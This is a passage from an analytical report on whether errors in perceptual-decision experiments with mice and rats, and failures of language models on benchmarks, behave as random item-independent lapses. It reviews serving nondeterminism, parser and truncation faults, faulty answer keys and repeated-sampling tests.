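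One study analysed 37 mice that turned a wheel to show on which side of a screen a striped pattern had appeared. It used the first 90 trials of each session, when both sides were equally likely. For every mouse, a model with three states predicted new choices better than the classic model, which assumes that lapses occur independently on each trial. In the engaged state, the mouse followed the stimulus closely. In the two biased states, it mostly favoured the left or the right. The engaged state typically lasted 24 trials and the biased states 13 and 12. Under the classic model with a lapse probability of 20%, a run of lapses would last 1.25 trials on average.

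Most of the lapses therefore came in runs. The mice switched states at least once in 83% of the 2,017 sessions, so the runs did not just reflect good and bad days. Response times also support the distinction between states. The researchers did not use them to fit the model, yet they differed between engaged and biased states in all 37 mice. For every mouse, a rival model in which strategy changes gradually was worse at predicting choices.

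Other studies have found similar states. *Strategy-dependent causal relationships between large-scale cortical activity and perceptual decisions* (Mohammadi, Pillow and colleagues, 2026) identified one engaged and two side-biased states in 54 mice doing a different task. *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* analyzed 123 mice and found that past choices, stimuli and rewards help predict when a mouse will switch between states.

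When lapses come in runs, an experiment provides less information than the same number of independent trials would. We can roughly estimate the effect by treating the two biased states as one that lasts 12.5 trials on average and alternates with an engaged state that lasts 24. A 90-trial session would then reveal about as much about how often the mouse is disengaged as six independent trials, even if the experimenter could see the states directly. Treating all 90 trials as independent would make the confidence interval nearly four times too narrow.

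The evidence that lapses come in runs is weaker for people. Ashwood and colleagues also analysed 27 people who compared patterns of moving dots, and a model with lasting states predicted the choices of 24 of them better than the classic model did. But these participants typically had two states, and they followed the stimulus fairly closely in both. The states differed mainly in which answer the participants favoured. This shows that people's biases persist from trial to trial, but not that their lapses come in runs.

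Past trials can also influence each decision directly. In *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses*, Gupta, DePasquale and colleagues (2024) studied 152 rats that heard clicks from the left and right and had to choose the side with more. In their model, the rat adds up noisy evidence until the total reaches one of two bounds, one for each answer. Recent successes and failures shift the starting total towards one bound. If it starts close to the wrong bound, a little noise can carry it across before strong evidence has built up. The paper calls these errors apparent lapses because they look random but depend on both the evidence and past trials.

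Adding this effect of history improved the model for 147 of the 152 rats, even after a penalty for the extra parameters. In a second experiment with six rats, errors were faster than correct responses, as expected if many errors begin near the wrong bound. But on average only 17% of the lapses in the large data set varied with trial history. The rest could be random, and the model of Gupta and colleagues still includes a separate share of choices that ignore the evidence.

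Another version of the model, in which an inattentive rat picks whichever side its recent history favours, fitted the data about as well. In that version, earlier trials affect which answer a lapse produces but need not affect whether the lapse happens, so ℓ could still be constant. Finding that earlier trials affect errors therefore doesn't show that they affect the lapse probability.

### Stimulus strength and the limit of the curve

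Whether lapses depend on stimulus strength is the hardest condition to test. Suppose that ℓ can vary with strength x in a two-alternative task where lapses lead to blind guesses. The probability of a correct response is

p(x) = 0.5 + 0.5 [1 − ℓ(x)] F(x)

The data determine only the product of 1 − ℓ(x) and F(x). A success rate of 74% could come from an observer with F = 0.5 who lapses on 4% of trials or from one with F = 0.533 who lapses on 10%. The experimenter can read ℓ from the curve only where F is practically 1, as on catch items.

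Sorting trials by the animal's state gives some indirect evidence on whether lapses are random. One of the mice studied by Ashwood and colleagues was right on 90% of trials in the engaged state and on 60% and 58% in the two biased states. If it had ignored the pattern in the biased states, it would have scored about 50%, because the pattern was equally likely to appear on either side. The pattern still had a weak effect on its choices in those states, so many of its errors were not lapses in the strict sense.

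Stronger stimuli provide a more direct test, because they separate errors on the easiest stimuli tested from errors at the limit of the curve, the only ones that Pisupati and colleagues count as lapses. The model of Gupta and colleagues shows how easily the two can be confused. If the bounds are at B and −B, the total starts at I, the evidence has strength μ and the noise has variance σ², the probability of reaching the correct bound B is

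P = [1 − exp(−2μ(B + I)/σ²)] / [1 − exp(−4μB/σ²)]

The table applies this formula to three imaginary observers, with B and σ² set to 1. The first always starts midway. The second starts at 0.8 or −0.8 equally often because of its history. The third starts midway but guesses blindly on 20% of trials.

| Strength of evidence μ | Starts midway | Start shifted by history | Lapses on 20% of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
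| 1 | 88.1% | 66.3% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 98.2% | 77.5% | 88.6% |
| 4 | nearly 100% | 89.9% | 90.0% |
| 8 | nearly 100% | 98.0% | 90.0% |
| 16 | nearly 100% | 99.9% | 90.0% |

If the strongest stimulus in the experiment has μ = 4, the second and third observers both fail on about 10% of the easiest trials. Their failure rates would differ if the stimuli were four times as strong, because the effect of history would almost vanish and the lapses would remain.

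The distinction is sound, but applying it requires either very strong stimuli or trust in the fitted curve. The rats that judged event rates never heard or saw a train slower than 9 or faster than 16 events per second, so their accuracy on more extreme trains is estimated from an assumed S-shaped curve. Gupta and colleagues warn that when the true curve approaches 100% slowly, fitting a standard S-shape wrongly counts some of the remaining errors as lapses. This could explain some of the 21% lapse probability for clicks. The near-perfect trials with a light at the correct port do not rule this out, because they replaced the rate judgement with a much simpler task.

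### What survives

The lapse rate can still correct a threshold when lapses come in runs. Suppose an observer is disengaged and ignores the stimulus on a fraction d of trials. If the experimenter presents the stimuli in random order, every stimulus strength gets the same share of disengaged trials on average. The average curve then follows the classic formula with ℓ = d, whether the disengaged trials are scattered or come in blocks. Ashwood and colleagues simulated an observer whose three states each last many trials, and its psychometric function looks just like the classic one. A good fit to the classic curve is therefore not evidence that the lapses were random.

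The rats that judged clicks and flashes provide a test of the correction on real data. If σ_A and σ_V measure the sensory noise for clicks and flashes, the lowest possible noise for the two together is

σ_M = (σ_A⁻² + σ_V⁻²)^(−1/2)

The rats seemed to do better than this theoretical limit when the fit included no lapse rate, one lapse rate for all conditions, or separate rates whose total could not exceed 10%. When Pisupati and colleagues removed the 10% cap, the rats' performance matched the limit. The correction worked even though, according to the researchers, the lapses were not random.

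The analysis worked only because it allowed the lapse rate to be large and to differ between kinds of stimulus. Two common ways of making the estimate more stable prevent this. Palamedes Toolbox recommends sharing one lapse rate across conditions, and Wichmann and Hill capped it at a few percent. Without these constraints, an analyst needs enough strong stimuli in every condition to estimate each lapse rate separately.

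Researchers still use the lapse rate in its classic form. *Active sensing during a visual perceptual decision-making task*, a 2026 study of mice, defines it as the probability of an error independent of contrast. *Regulation of the decision threshold by the locus coeruleus*, also from 2026, fits a mixture of stimulus-driven and random choices. Such fits can estimate thresholds well when the curve levels off within the range tested. But the fitted rate applies only to the stimuli, rewards and stretch of trials that produced it, and its confidence interval has to allow for runs of lapses, for instance by resampling whole sessions instead of single trials. Using the rate to dismiss a failure as noise, in a rat or a language model, requires separate evidence on all four conditions.

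## Which language model failures could count as lapses

To decide whether a language model's failure is a lapse, an evaluator has to find where the failure arose. The model writes text and a serving system delivers it. Test software then extracts an answer or runs the code, and a scorer compares the result with an answer key. A fault at any of these steps can produce a failing score on an item the model could have solved.

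| Where the failure arises | Examples | Does its chance depend on the item? | Would a user meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Drifting to another task, endless repetition, an unlucky token | Yes, mostly through difficulty and length | Yes |
| Serving system | Corrupted text, numerical differences between runs | Corruption mainly through length, numerical differences through the model's uncertainty | Yes, on the same servers |
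| Test software | Timeouts, lost tool calls, unreadable answers | Usually, through length and format | Only if the product has similar limits or software |
| Answer key | A correct answer marked wrong | Entirely | No |

The last column matters because a failure that users also encounter makes the deployed system less reliable, even if it reveals nothing about the model's competence. A failure that occurs only in the test is not evidence of how reliable the deployed system is or how competent the model is.

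### Failures in the model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, changes the probabilities by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling. If the right token has a probability of 99% and a wrong one 1%, the software draws the wrong one once in 100 times at a temperature of 1 and about once in 10,000 at 0.5. At zero, it always takes the most probable token.

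A wrong token sampled by chance resembles a human observer's blink, but its probability depends on the item, because the model gives wrong tokens more probability where it is uncertain. The chance of failure also depends on the length of the task. If each step carries an independent risk q of an error that ruins the attempt, an attempt with n steps fails with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q at 0.1%, that is 1% for 10 steps, 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. Even a fault that occurs at random steps therefore ruins long tasks far more often than short ones, unless the model recovers from it. The same arithmetic applies to dropped connections and lost tool calls.

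A single token can start a model drifting off task, because everything the model has written becomes input for what it writes next. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate business software, one agent repeated the same task from an identical starting state, and its scores ranged from 0, where it passed none of the checks, to 0.679. The scores do not show whether it drifted to another task or did the right one badly. Scores varied most on complex tasks that spanned several applications and least on simple operations. *SaaS-Bench* attributes this to the number of decisions at which two runs can diverge.

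Endless repetition also depends on the item. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave competition mathematics problems to models that reason at length before answering. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same long sequence at least 20 times. At temperature zero, the small model OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest problems and 13% of those to the easiest. Across all problems, it looped in 30% of responses, while its larger teacher model looped in 4%.

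Pipis and colleagues attribute loops to steps that are hard to learn. Suppose the writer in the training examples makes progress 70% of the time and restates an earlier fact 30% of the time. A small model that has not learned which of five possible next steps is right divides the 70% among them, giving each 14%. Restating the fact, at 30%, is then the most probable single action, so at temperature zero the model always does it. Each repetition makes another more probable. A higher temperature breaks most loops, so whether a fresh sample succeeds depends on the temperature as well as the model.

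### Variation between identical runs

Setting the temperature to zero removes random sampling, but identical requests can still produce different answers because of numerical differences in the serving system. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) separates these two sources of randomness. Fixing the random seed makes the sampling repeatable but has no effect on the numerical differences.

Those differences come from rounding. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, attribute changes in the order to parallel calculations on graphics processors (GPUs). Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) rejects part of that explanation. The company repeated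 one matrix multiplication on a GPU 1,000 times and got exactly the same result each time. It argues that servers process several users' requests together, and that the order of additions changes with the number of requests. Users cannot see how busy the server is, so the effect looks random to them.

To test this, Thinking Machines Lab sent a model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company switched to software that adds numbers in the same order no matter how many requests it is handling, all 1,000 replies were identical. This is strong evidence for the company's explanation, at least on a fixed set of hardware. Both birthplaces are correct, so replies can differ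 in wording and still get the same score.

Scores can change too. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and number of simultaneous requests. One model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation across the combinations of 9 percentage points with the usual 16-bit numbers and zero with 32-bit numbers. The competition has only 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1 point.

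Rounding can change the chosen token only when the top two are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, and "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found the same pattern in four models. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 barely moved. Numerical variation resembles the sensory noise that shapes the psychometric function more than it resembles a lapse, because it matters most when no token is clearly favored.

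Small differences between an agent's runs grow because each action changes what the agent sees next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) had agents attempt 500 software repairs ten times each under 12 combinations of model, agent software and temperature. Within a single combination, the success rates of the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation. Runs usually diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

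Their results can also show whether the failures behave like lapses. Suppose an agent cannot do some tasks and fails the others only by lapsing, with the same lapse probability on every task. The share of tasks solved per attempt and the share solved at least once in five attempts then determine that probability. It is 35% for the agent built on DeepSWE-preview and 17% for the one built on Devstral-2. Under the same assumptions, we can predict how many tasks each agent would solve in all five attempts.

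| Model | Solved per attempt | Solved at least once in five | Solved all five times | Prediction if all variation were lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 6% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 31% |

Both agents succeeded on every attempt at far more tasks than the lapse model predicts. Their failures were concentrated on particular tasks, and they almost never failed the others. A failure that disappears on a second attempt is therefore not necessarily a lapse.

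### Faults in the serving system

The best-documented serving faults affected Anthropic's Claude models in August and September 2025. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a wrong setting introduced on some servers on 25 August occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English replies, and some code contained syntax errors. The fault lasted until 28 August for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 and until 2 September for Sonnet 4. It did not affect customers using Claude through other companies' platforms.

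This fault comes close to a lapse, since nothing suggests that it was more likely on some questions than on others. The damage would still vary with the task. A stray Chinese character leaves an essay readable but can stop a program from running, and a long reply gives the fault more chances to occur. The lapse rate would also have applied only to those servers during those days, so an evaluator who tested Sonnet 4 a week earlier would have missed the fault.

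Another of the faults sent requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). A misrouted request could still get a good answer, so that figure is not a lapse rate. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so bad replies could come in runs, like the disengaged stretches in mice, and asking again in the same conversation would not have given an independent sample.

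Other serving problems are constant. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compared programs that run the same models and traced some of the score differences to default settings. One program, Ollama, penalises tokens that have already appeared, but mathematical solutions often have to repeat numbers. Turning the penalty off raised one model's accuracy on school mathematics problems by 11.67 percentage points. Removing a hidden marker that some programs add at the start of the text raised accuracy by up to 8.34 points. Users of these programs would meet the same errors, but the errors are not lapses because every new sample is generated under the same settings.

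Users can also encounter faults that an evaluator never sees. In 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced another round of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and related products. The changes did not affect the API, which other software uses to reach the models, so a benchmark run through it would have shown no decline.

### Failures in the test software

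Most benchmarks use a short program, called a parser, to find the final answer in a model's reply. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, scored one set of replies to 1,319 school mathematics problems with three parsers. Taking the last number in the reply gave an accuracy of 90.4%, and taking the number after a set marker gave 87.9%. Searching for phrases such as "answer is" gave only 54.6%, because that parser often picked up a number from the middle of the working.

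How often a parser fails depends on the task. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, asked 36 models to end each reply with "Final answer:" and the answer. On open-ended mathematics, the parser failed to read more than 60% of the replies from Llama-3 70B, which lowered the model's measured accuracy by 29 percentage points. On multiple-choice questions, it could read almost every reply from many of the larger models. Parsers can also misread numbers. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes one that treats every full stop as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it, so it would read the German 1.000, which means one thousand, as one.

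*Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports a lower and steadier rate: 1.5% of 345,600 multiple-choice replies had no readable option, with a range of 0.9% to 2.3% across question languages. This is closer to what a lapse rate would look like, although the rate could still differ greatly between questions even when the averages for each language are similar.

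Researchers disagree about how to score unreadable replies. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* counts them as wrong. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) leaves them out of its accuracy figures, although it attributes them to the models. Of its unreadable replies, 47% gave contradictory answers, 31% buried the answer in thousands of tokens and 22% were pathological, such as one character repeated endlessly. Leaving these replies out inflates the score if they are more common on hard questions. A person could easily find a buried answer, but contradictory answers would be a problem for any user.

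Agents need more test software because they run programs and wait for the results. If the software loses a tool call, the agent may wait until time runs out or continue without information it needs. The agent may also run out of memory. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reported tests of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six resource settings. The strictest gave each task exactly its specified resources, and the loosest had no cap. Infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of attempts under the strictest setting, 2.1% with three times the specified resources and 0.5% with no cap. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no cap than under the strictest setting.

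Only part of that gain came from preventing crashes. gu-log's *Anthropic Exposes AI Benchmarks' Dirty Secret* (2026), a blog post about the experiment, reports that infrastructure errors fell by 1.6 points between triple resources and no cap, while the score rose by almost 4. Preventing a crash can add at most one success, so more than half of this increase came from attempts that would not have crashed. The extra memory and processing power most likely let the agent use methods that the tighter limit ruled out. These non-crash failures depended on what each task required, so they were not lapses. Users would see them only if their own computers were similarly limited.

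Test software can also fail on nearly every item. Verma tested a model on multiple-choice questions and got scores of 75% to 77% with three compatible methods. A fourth method, which read the probabilities of the answer letters at a position where the model did not reliably put its answer, gave a score of 21%, about what guessing would give. A failure this uniform meets the requirement that its probability not depend on the item, but rerunning the item would not fix it.

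### Errors in the answer key

When the answer key is wrong or a task's checks are faulty, a correct solution fails every time, however capable the model is. The fault is in the test, so users would never encounter it. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, including faulty checks, unclear instructions and environments that had changed since release. Correcting them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 percentage points but barely changed their ranking. An evaluator who fitted a curve to the original scores could have mistaken these defects for lapses. Repeated attempts would reveal the difference, because failures caused by a wrong key recur on the same items.

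### Refusals and truncated answers

Refusals and truncated answers are common and harder to classify. Terminal-Bench reports that they account for most of the remaining errors in version 4.0, which allows eight hours per task so that the leading models rarely run out of time.

Refusals are not lapses, because they depend on what the item asks. Developers train models to decline certain requests, and a model that refuses a task once will often refuse it again, although it may be inconsistent on borderline requests. Refusals are not evidence of inability either, since a model that refuses a programming task might have been able to do it. Terminal-Bench removed two tasks from version 4.0 because of refusals. In a safety test, refusal may be the behavior the evaluator wants to measure. Evaluators should therefore report refusals separately.

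An answer is truncated when it reaches its length limit. Verma changed only this limit and measured one model's accuracy on the school mathematics problems.

| Limit in tokens | Replies that reached the limit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 0.1% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.6% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.0% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.2% |

With a 256-token limit, 51.6% of the answers were right, but only 40.8% of the replies ended before the limit. At least a tenth of all replies therefore gave the correct answer and then continued until the software cut them off, so reaching the limit does not always mean failing. In a separate run where the model reasoned before answering, it used all 256 tokens on reasoning and scored 8.4%.

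Truncation depends partly on the item, because answers to problems that need more working are more likely to reach the length limit, but it is also partly random. Yuan and colleagues found that the length of a reasoning model's answer to the same competition problem could vary by thousands of tokens between hardware configurations, so an answer that was cut off might fit on a second attempt. A model stuck in a loop also reaches the limit, and an evaluator has to read the text to tell whether it was making progress. Users encounter truncation too if their product has a similar limit. An evaluator can largely remove the problem by raising the limit until accuracy stops improving. In another of Verma's experiments, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens changed only seven of 1,319 answers and corrected none. If an answer still reaches a generous limit, its length probably reflects how the model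 works on that problem.

### A working definition

In AI evaluation, a failure counts as a lapse only if it is equally likely on every item and a fresh sample usually succeeds. Knowing whether the failure came from the serving system or the model is not enough to classify it, because serving faults can be random or constant, and a model's own errors can vary from run to run and still depend on the item.

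The equal-chance requirement rules out loops, most truncated answers and most of the variation between agents' runs, because they are more common on some items than on others. The requirement about fresh samples rules out wrong answer keys, harmful default settings and scoring methods that fail on everything. Brief serving faults and lost connections come closest to meeting both requirements if the items are similar in length. If lengths differ, an evaluator has to estimate the risk per step before treating these failures as lapses.

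Suppose a model attempts each of 100 easy items ten times and succeeds in 98% of its attempts. If the 20 failures are lapses, they should fall on about 18 different items, and the model should fail only one or two items more than once. If it instead fails two items all ten times, it cannot do them or the answer key is wrong. Patterns in between mean that the chance of failure varies from item to item. The ten attempts at each item should be spread over time and use separate conversations, since a temporary server fault could otherwise spoil all ten.

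The items in this test have to be easy, as catch items do, because a fresh sample will probably fail a hard item whether or not the first failure was a lapse.

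## Whether model errors on easy questions depend on the question

In most tests that gave recent models the same or similar items several times, errors recurred on particular items, a pattern lapses would not produce. Some failures are still random, but they probably affect less than 2% of responses to short, clear questions.

### The repeated-sampling test

Suppose a model attempts each of 200 easy items ten times and fails 3% of the 2,000 attempts. Its average score is 97% whichever items the 60 failures fall on. If the failures are lapses, the model has a 0.97¹⁰, or 74%, chance of passing all ten attempts at a given item, so it should fail about 52 items at least once. The chance that it fails any of the 200 items six or more times is about 1 in 36,000. If the failures instead come from items the model cannot do, it may fail six items on all ten attempts and never fail the other 194.

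Real results can lie between these extremes, and the table includes two such mixtures. In the first, the model always fails three items and lapses on 1.5% of attempts at the other 197. In the second, each item has its own failure rate, which is close to zero for most items and high for a few.

| Pattern | Items with at least one failure | Items that fail six or more times | Chance that a failed item fails again | ρ |
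|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lapses only | 52 | 0 | 3% | 0 |
| Six items always fail | 6 | 6 | 100% | 1 |
| Three items always fail, lapses on the rest | 31 | 3 | 51% | 0.49 |
| Failure rate varies from item to item | 25 | 2 | 32% | 0.30 |

The last column is the intraclass correlation, ρ = A/(A + B), where A is the variance of the failure rate between items and B is the average variance between attempts at the same item. If the overall failure rate is p, an item that fails on one attempt will fail on another with probability p + ρ(1 − p). *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) splits the errors in models' numerical estimates in the same way. It also corrects A for the noise in each item's average, because that noise would make random failures look partly tied to items.

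The difference matters in practice because majority voting over several samples corrects lapses but not errors that recur.

Ten attempts per item reliably separate very high failure rates from very low ones, but not the rates in between. An item with a true failure rate of 30% has a 15% chance of failing at most once in ten attempts, and about 7 of 200 items that the model fails only through lapses will fail at least twice. In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) made 40 attempts per model and item, because a single attempt cannot separate chance variation from an item's effect on a particular model. With 40 attempts, flagging items that fail at least five times would catch almost every item with a 30% failure rate and wrongly flag only one or two of the 200.

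When per-item results are unpublished, the variation in total scores between runs can still help show whether errors depend on the question. With n items, the standard deviation of the total score between runs is the square root of (1 − ρ)p(1 − p)/n. In the example, it is 1.2 percentage points if all errors are lapses, 0.9 if three items always fail, and zero if the same six always fail. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) found standard deviations of only 0.1 to 0.6 points, and warns that a stable model can still be wrong every time on certain items, such as those with restrictive wording.

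### Errors in the answer key

A wrong answer key also makes failures recur, so an evaluator has to correct the key before drawing conclusions about the model. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) did this for 15 older benchmarks in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, taking a random sample of questions from the large ones. They gave the questions to several models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They then corrected errors in the key and removed ambiguous or contradictory questions. They call the results platinum benchmarks, meaning that a perfect score should be possible.

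The table shows the average number of errors per model on five of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Errors before cleaning | Errors after cleaning | Share caused by the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD2.0 (reading comprehension) | 56.2 | 9.9 | 82% |
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |
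| MMLU high school mathematics | 20.5 | 19.5 | 5% |

An evaluator who treated the original SVAMP errors as lapses would have been wrong about at least three quarters of them.

The models still made real errors on the cleaned benchmarks. The best of the 24 models, OpenAI's o1 at its highest reasoning setting, failed 2 of 274 school mathematics questions. All 24 date from January 2025 or earlier, so their error counts do not describe newer models. Each model answered each question only once, so the counts cannot show whether a model would fail the same question again.

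However, different models failed the same questions. They averaged 15 errors in 195 questions on the Winograd benchmark, and most models failed one in which a person stirs coffee with a pen and the model has to say what got full of ink. If each model's errors had fallen on questions at random, the chance of more than half the models failing the same question would have been less than one in a million.

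Vendrow and colleagues also found two patterns in the errors and confirmed them by generating more questions of the same kind. When asked which of two events happened second, three models named the first event more than 85% of the time, while other models had no trouble. An early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up the result of a division that was already a whole number. It made this error on 20% of problems whose answer was a prime number, and less often when the answer had many divisors. It may have failed the same fifth of the prime problems every time, or failed each of them about a fifth of the time. Either way, its failure rate depended on the numbers in the problem, whereas a lapse rate is the same for every question.

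### Repeated runs of recent models

Several tests from 2026 gave models the same or nearly the same items more than once. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) had six models follow paths through 300 images and report sequences of eight colours, three times per image. It used Cohen's kappa to measure how well a model's runs agreed on which images it got wrong. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it equals ρ if the runs have equal failure rates. It ranged from 0.64 for Kimi-K3 to 0.96 for GLM-4.6V, with GPT-5.4 at 0.78. When two runs failed on the same image, they gave the same wrong sequence 42% to 74% of the time, although a great many wrong sequences were possible. Part of the agreement on which images the models got wrong may reflect difficulty, because the images came from three levels of visual density.

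*MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions that mortgage lenders ask about bank statements and loan applications, with two sets of documents for each question and answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 10.7 times as likely to fail with one set when it had failed with the other as when it had succeeded. The ratio was 6.8 for GPT-5.5 and 3.0 for a small Mistral model. Gemini answered 77% of cases exactly right overall. If the two sets were equally hard, these figures imply that it failed with one set about 76% of the time when it had failed with the other, and about 7% of the time when it had succeeded.

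Toles and colleagues conclude that most errors come from false beliefs rather than chance. The ratio rules out a failure rate that is the same for every question, but it does not prove their conclusion on its own, because it would also exceed 1 if the model answered hard questions at random and easy ones correctly.

Models also failed repeatedly on hard items in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), which drew repeated samples on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Several people ran the test separately, and a case was confidently wrong if the samples agreed on a wrong answer. For gpt-4.1, 28% of cases were confidently wrong for every person who ran the test, and 50% were for at least one. A few of these questions seem to be ambiguous or mislabelled.

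Repeated failures are more informative on easy questions than on hard ones, where they are expected. For *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model ten times whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. According to a forum post about the results, *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*, only five models were right every time. GPT-5 was right seven times, while GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and every Llama and Mistral model were never right. Lapses cannot explain ten wrong answers out of ten, since even a model that picked at random on every attempt would get all ten wrong only once in 1,024 tests. However, the question is not quite easy enough for a catch item. According to a summary on daily.dev, only 71.5% of 10,000 people answered it correctly.

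### Which wrong answer the model gives

Comparing wrong answers to the same item also helps distinguish lapses from misconceptions. If a lapsed model picks one of four options at random, its wrong answers should spread evenly over the three wrong options, so two wrong answers to the same item should match a third of the time. With a misconception, they should nearly always match. In the 200-item example, lapses would produce only about eight pairs of wrong answers to the same item, while six items that the model always fails would produce 270. The test is therefore good at detecting misconceptions but needs many more attempts to confirm lapses.

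Wrong answers can also be spread unevenly across the options without any misconception, because models tend to favour certain positions in the list. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* sampled 50 answers to each of 48 GPQA questions in each of three option orders, the original and two shuffled ones. Option D came up too rarely, whatever its content. A model that ignored the question might show the same preference, so the evaluator should shuffle the options between attempts and check whether the errors stay with the same content or the same letter.

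Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, analysed wrong answers on a much larger scale, with 189 models and 31,554 multiple-choice items from 14 benchmarks. For each item, they recorded the probability that a model gave to every option as its immediate answer, without any reasoning first. They started from a model used in educational testing, in which a test taker with ability θ picks option k with probability

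P(k) = exp(a_k θ + c_k) / Σ_j exp(a_j θ + c_j)

Here c_k is the option's general appeal, and a_k is how that appeal changes with ability. One wrong option may attract weak models, and another may attract stronger ones that know part of the answer. Knowing which option a model chose gave about twice as much information about its ability as knowing only whether it was right. If wrong answers were random picks, the choice of option would have added no information. Fei and colleagues also ranked models from their wrong answers alone, and this ranking correlated at 0.94 with the one from complete responses.

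Fei and colleagues' full model also allows for guessing, as a fixed preference for certain letters that takes over as items become too hard. This is more like guessing at a weak stimulus than lapsing. Leaving it out lowered prediction accuracy only from 83.95% to 83.80%. They also compared standard item response models with and without an upper limit below 100% on the probability of a correct answer to each item, which plays the role of a lapse rate. Adding the limit raised accuracy from 82.27% to 82.32% and made the predicted probabilities slightly worse.

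These results show that most wrong answers on multiple-choice tests depend on the question. They don't rule out rare lapses, because the data are probabilities for an immediate answer, without the long reasoning during which a model might go off task.

### Rewording the question

If failures are lapses, rewording a question without making it harder should not change its failure rate. The best-known test of this kind, in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026), uses the Alice in Wonderland problems. Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model has to say how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too. The researchers made four variations that differ only in the numbers, none larger than 7, and gave each to a model at least 30 times.

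A 2023 version of GPT-4 attempted each variation 60 times. Under three different sets of instructions, it was right almost every time on one variation and almost never on another. With 60 attempts, the standard error of a success rate is at most 6.5 percentage points, so chance cannot explain a gap of nearly 100 points.

To test whether the numbers or the family relationships caused the errors, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the same setting but asked for Alice's total number of siblings, the number of girls, or the number of brothers her sister has. Models reliably solved all variations of these control problems. On the original problems, early reasoning models such as o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than older models, but their scores still differed widely between variations. Training on similar problems raised a small Llama model from zero to strong performance on all variations,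 so success on an easy item can depend on the model's training data.

*MortarBench* provides an example from newer models. Toles and colleagues added deposits to bank statements, changed only the sender's name, and asked which deposits could be of foreign origin. Across seven models, 15.7% of deposits from senders with English names were labeled as possibly foreign, compared with 74.0% for non-English names. The rate was 92.4% for names in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script and 52.9% for the same names in Latin letters. The question's wording makes it debatable which responses are errors, but the responses clearly depended on how the name was written.

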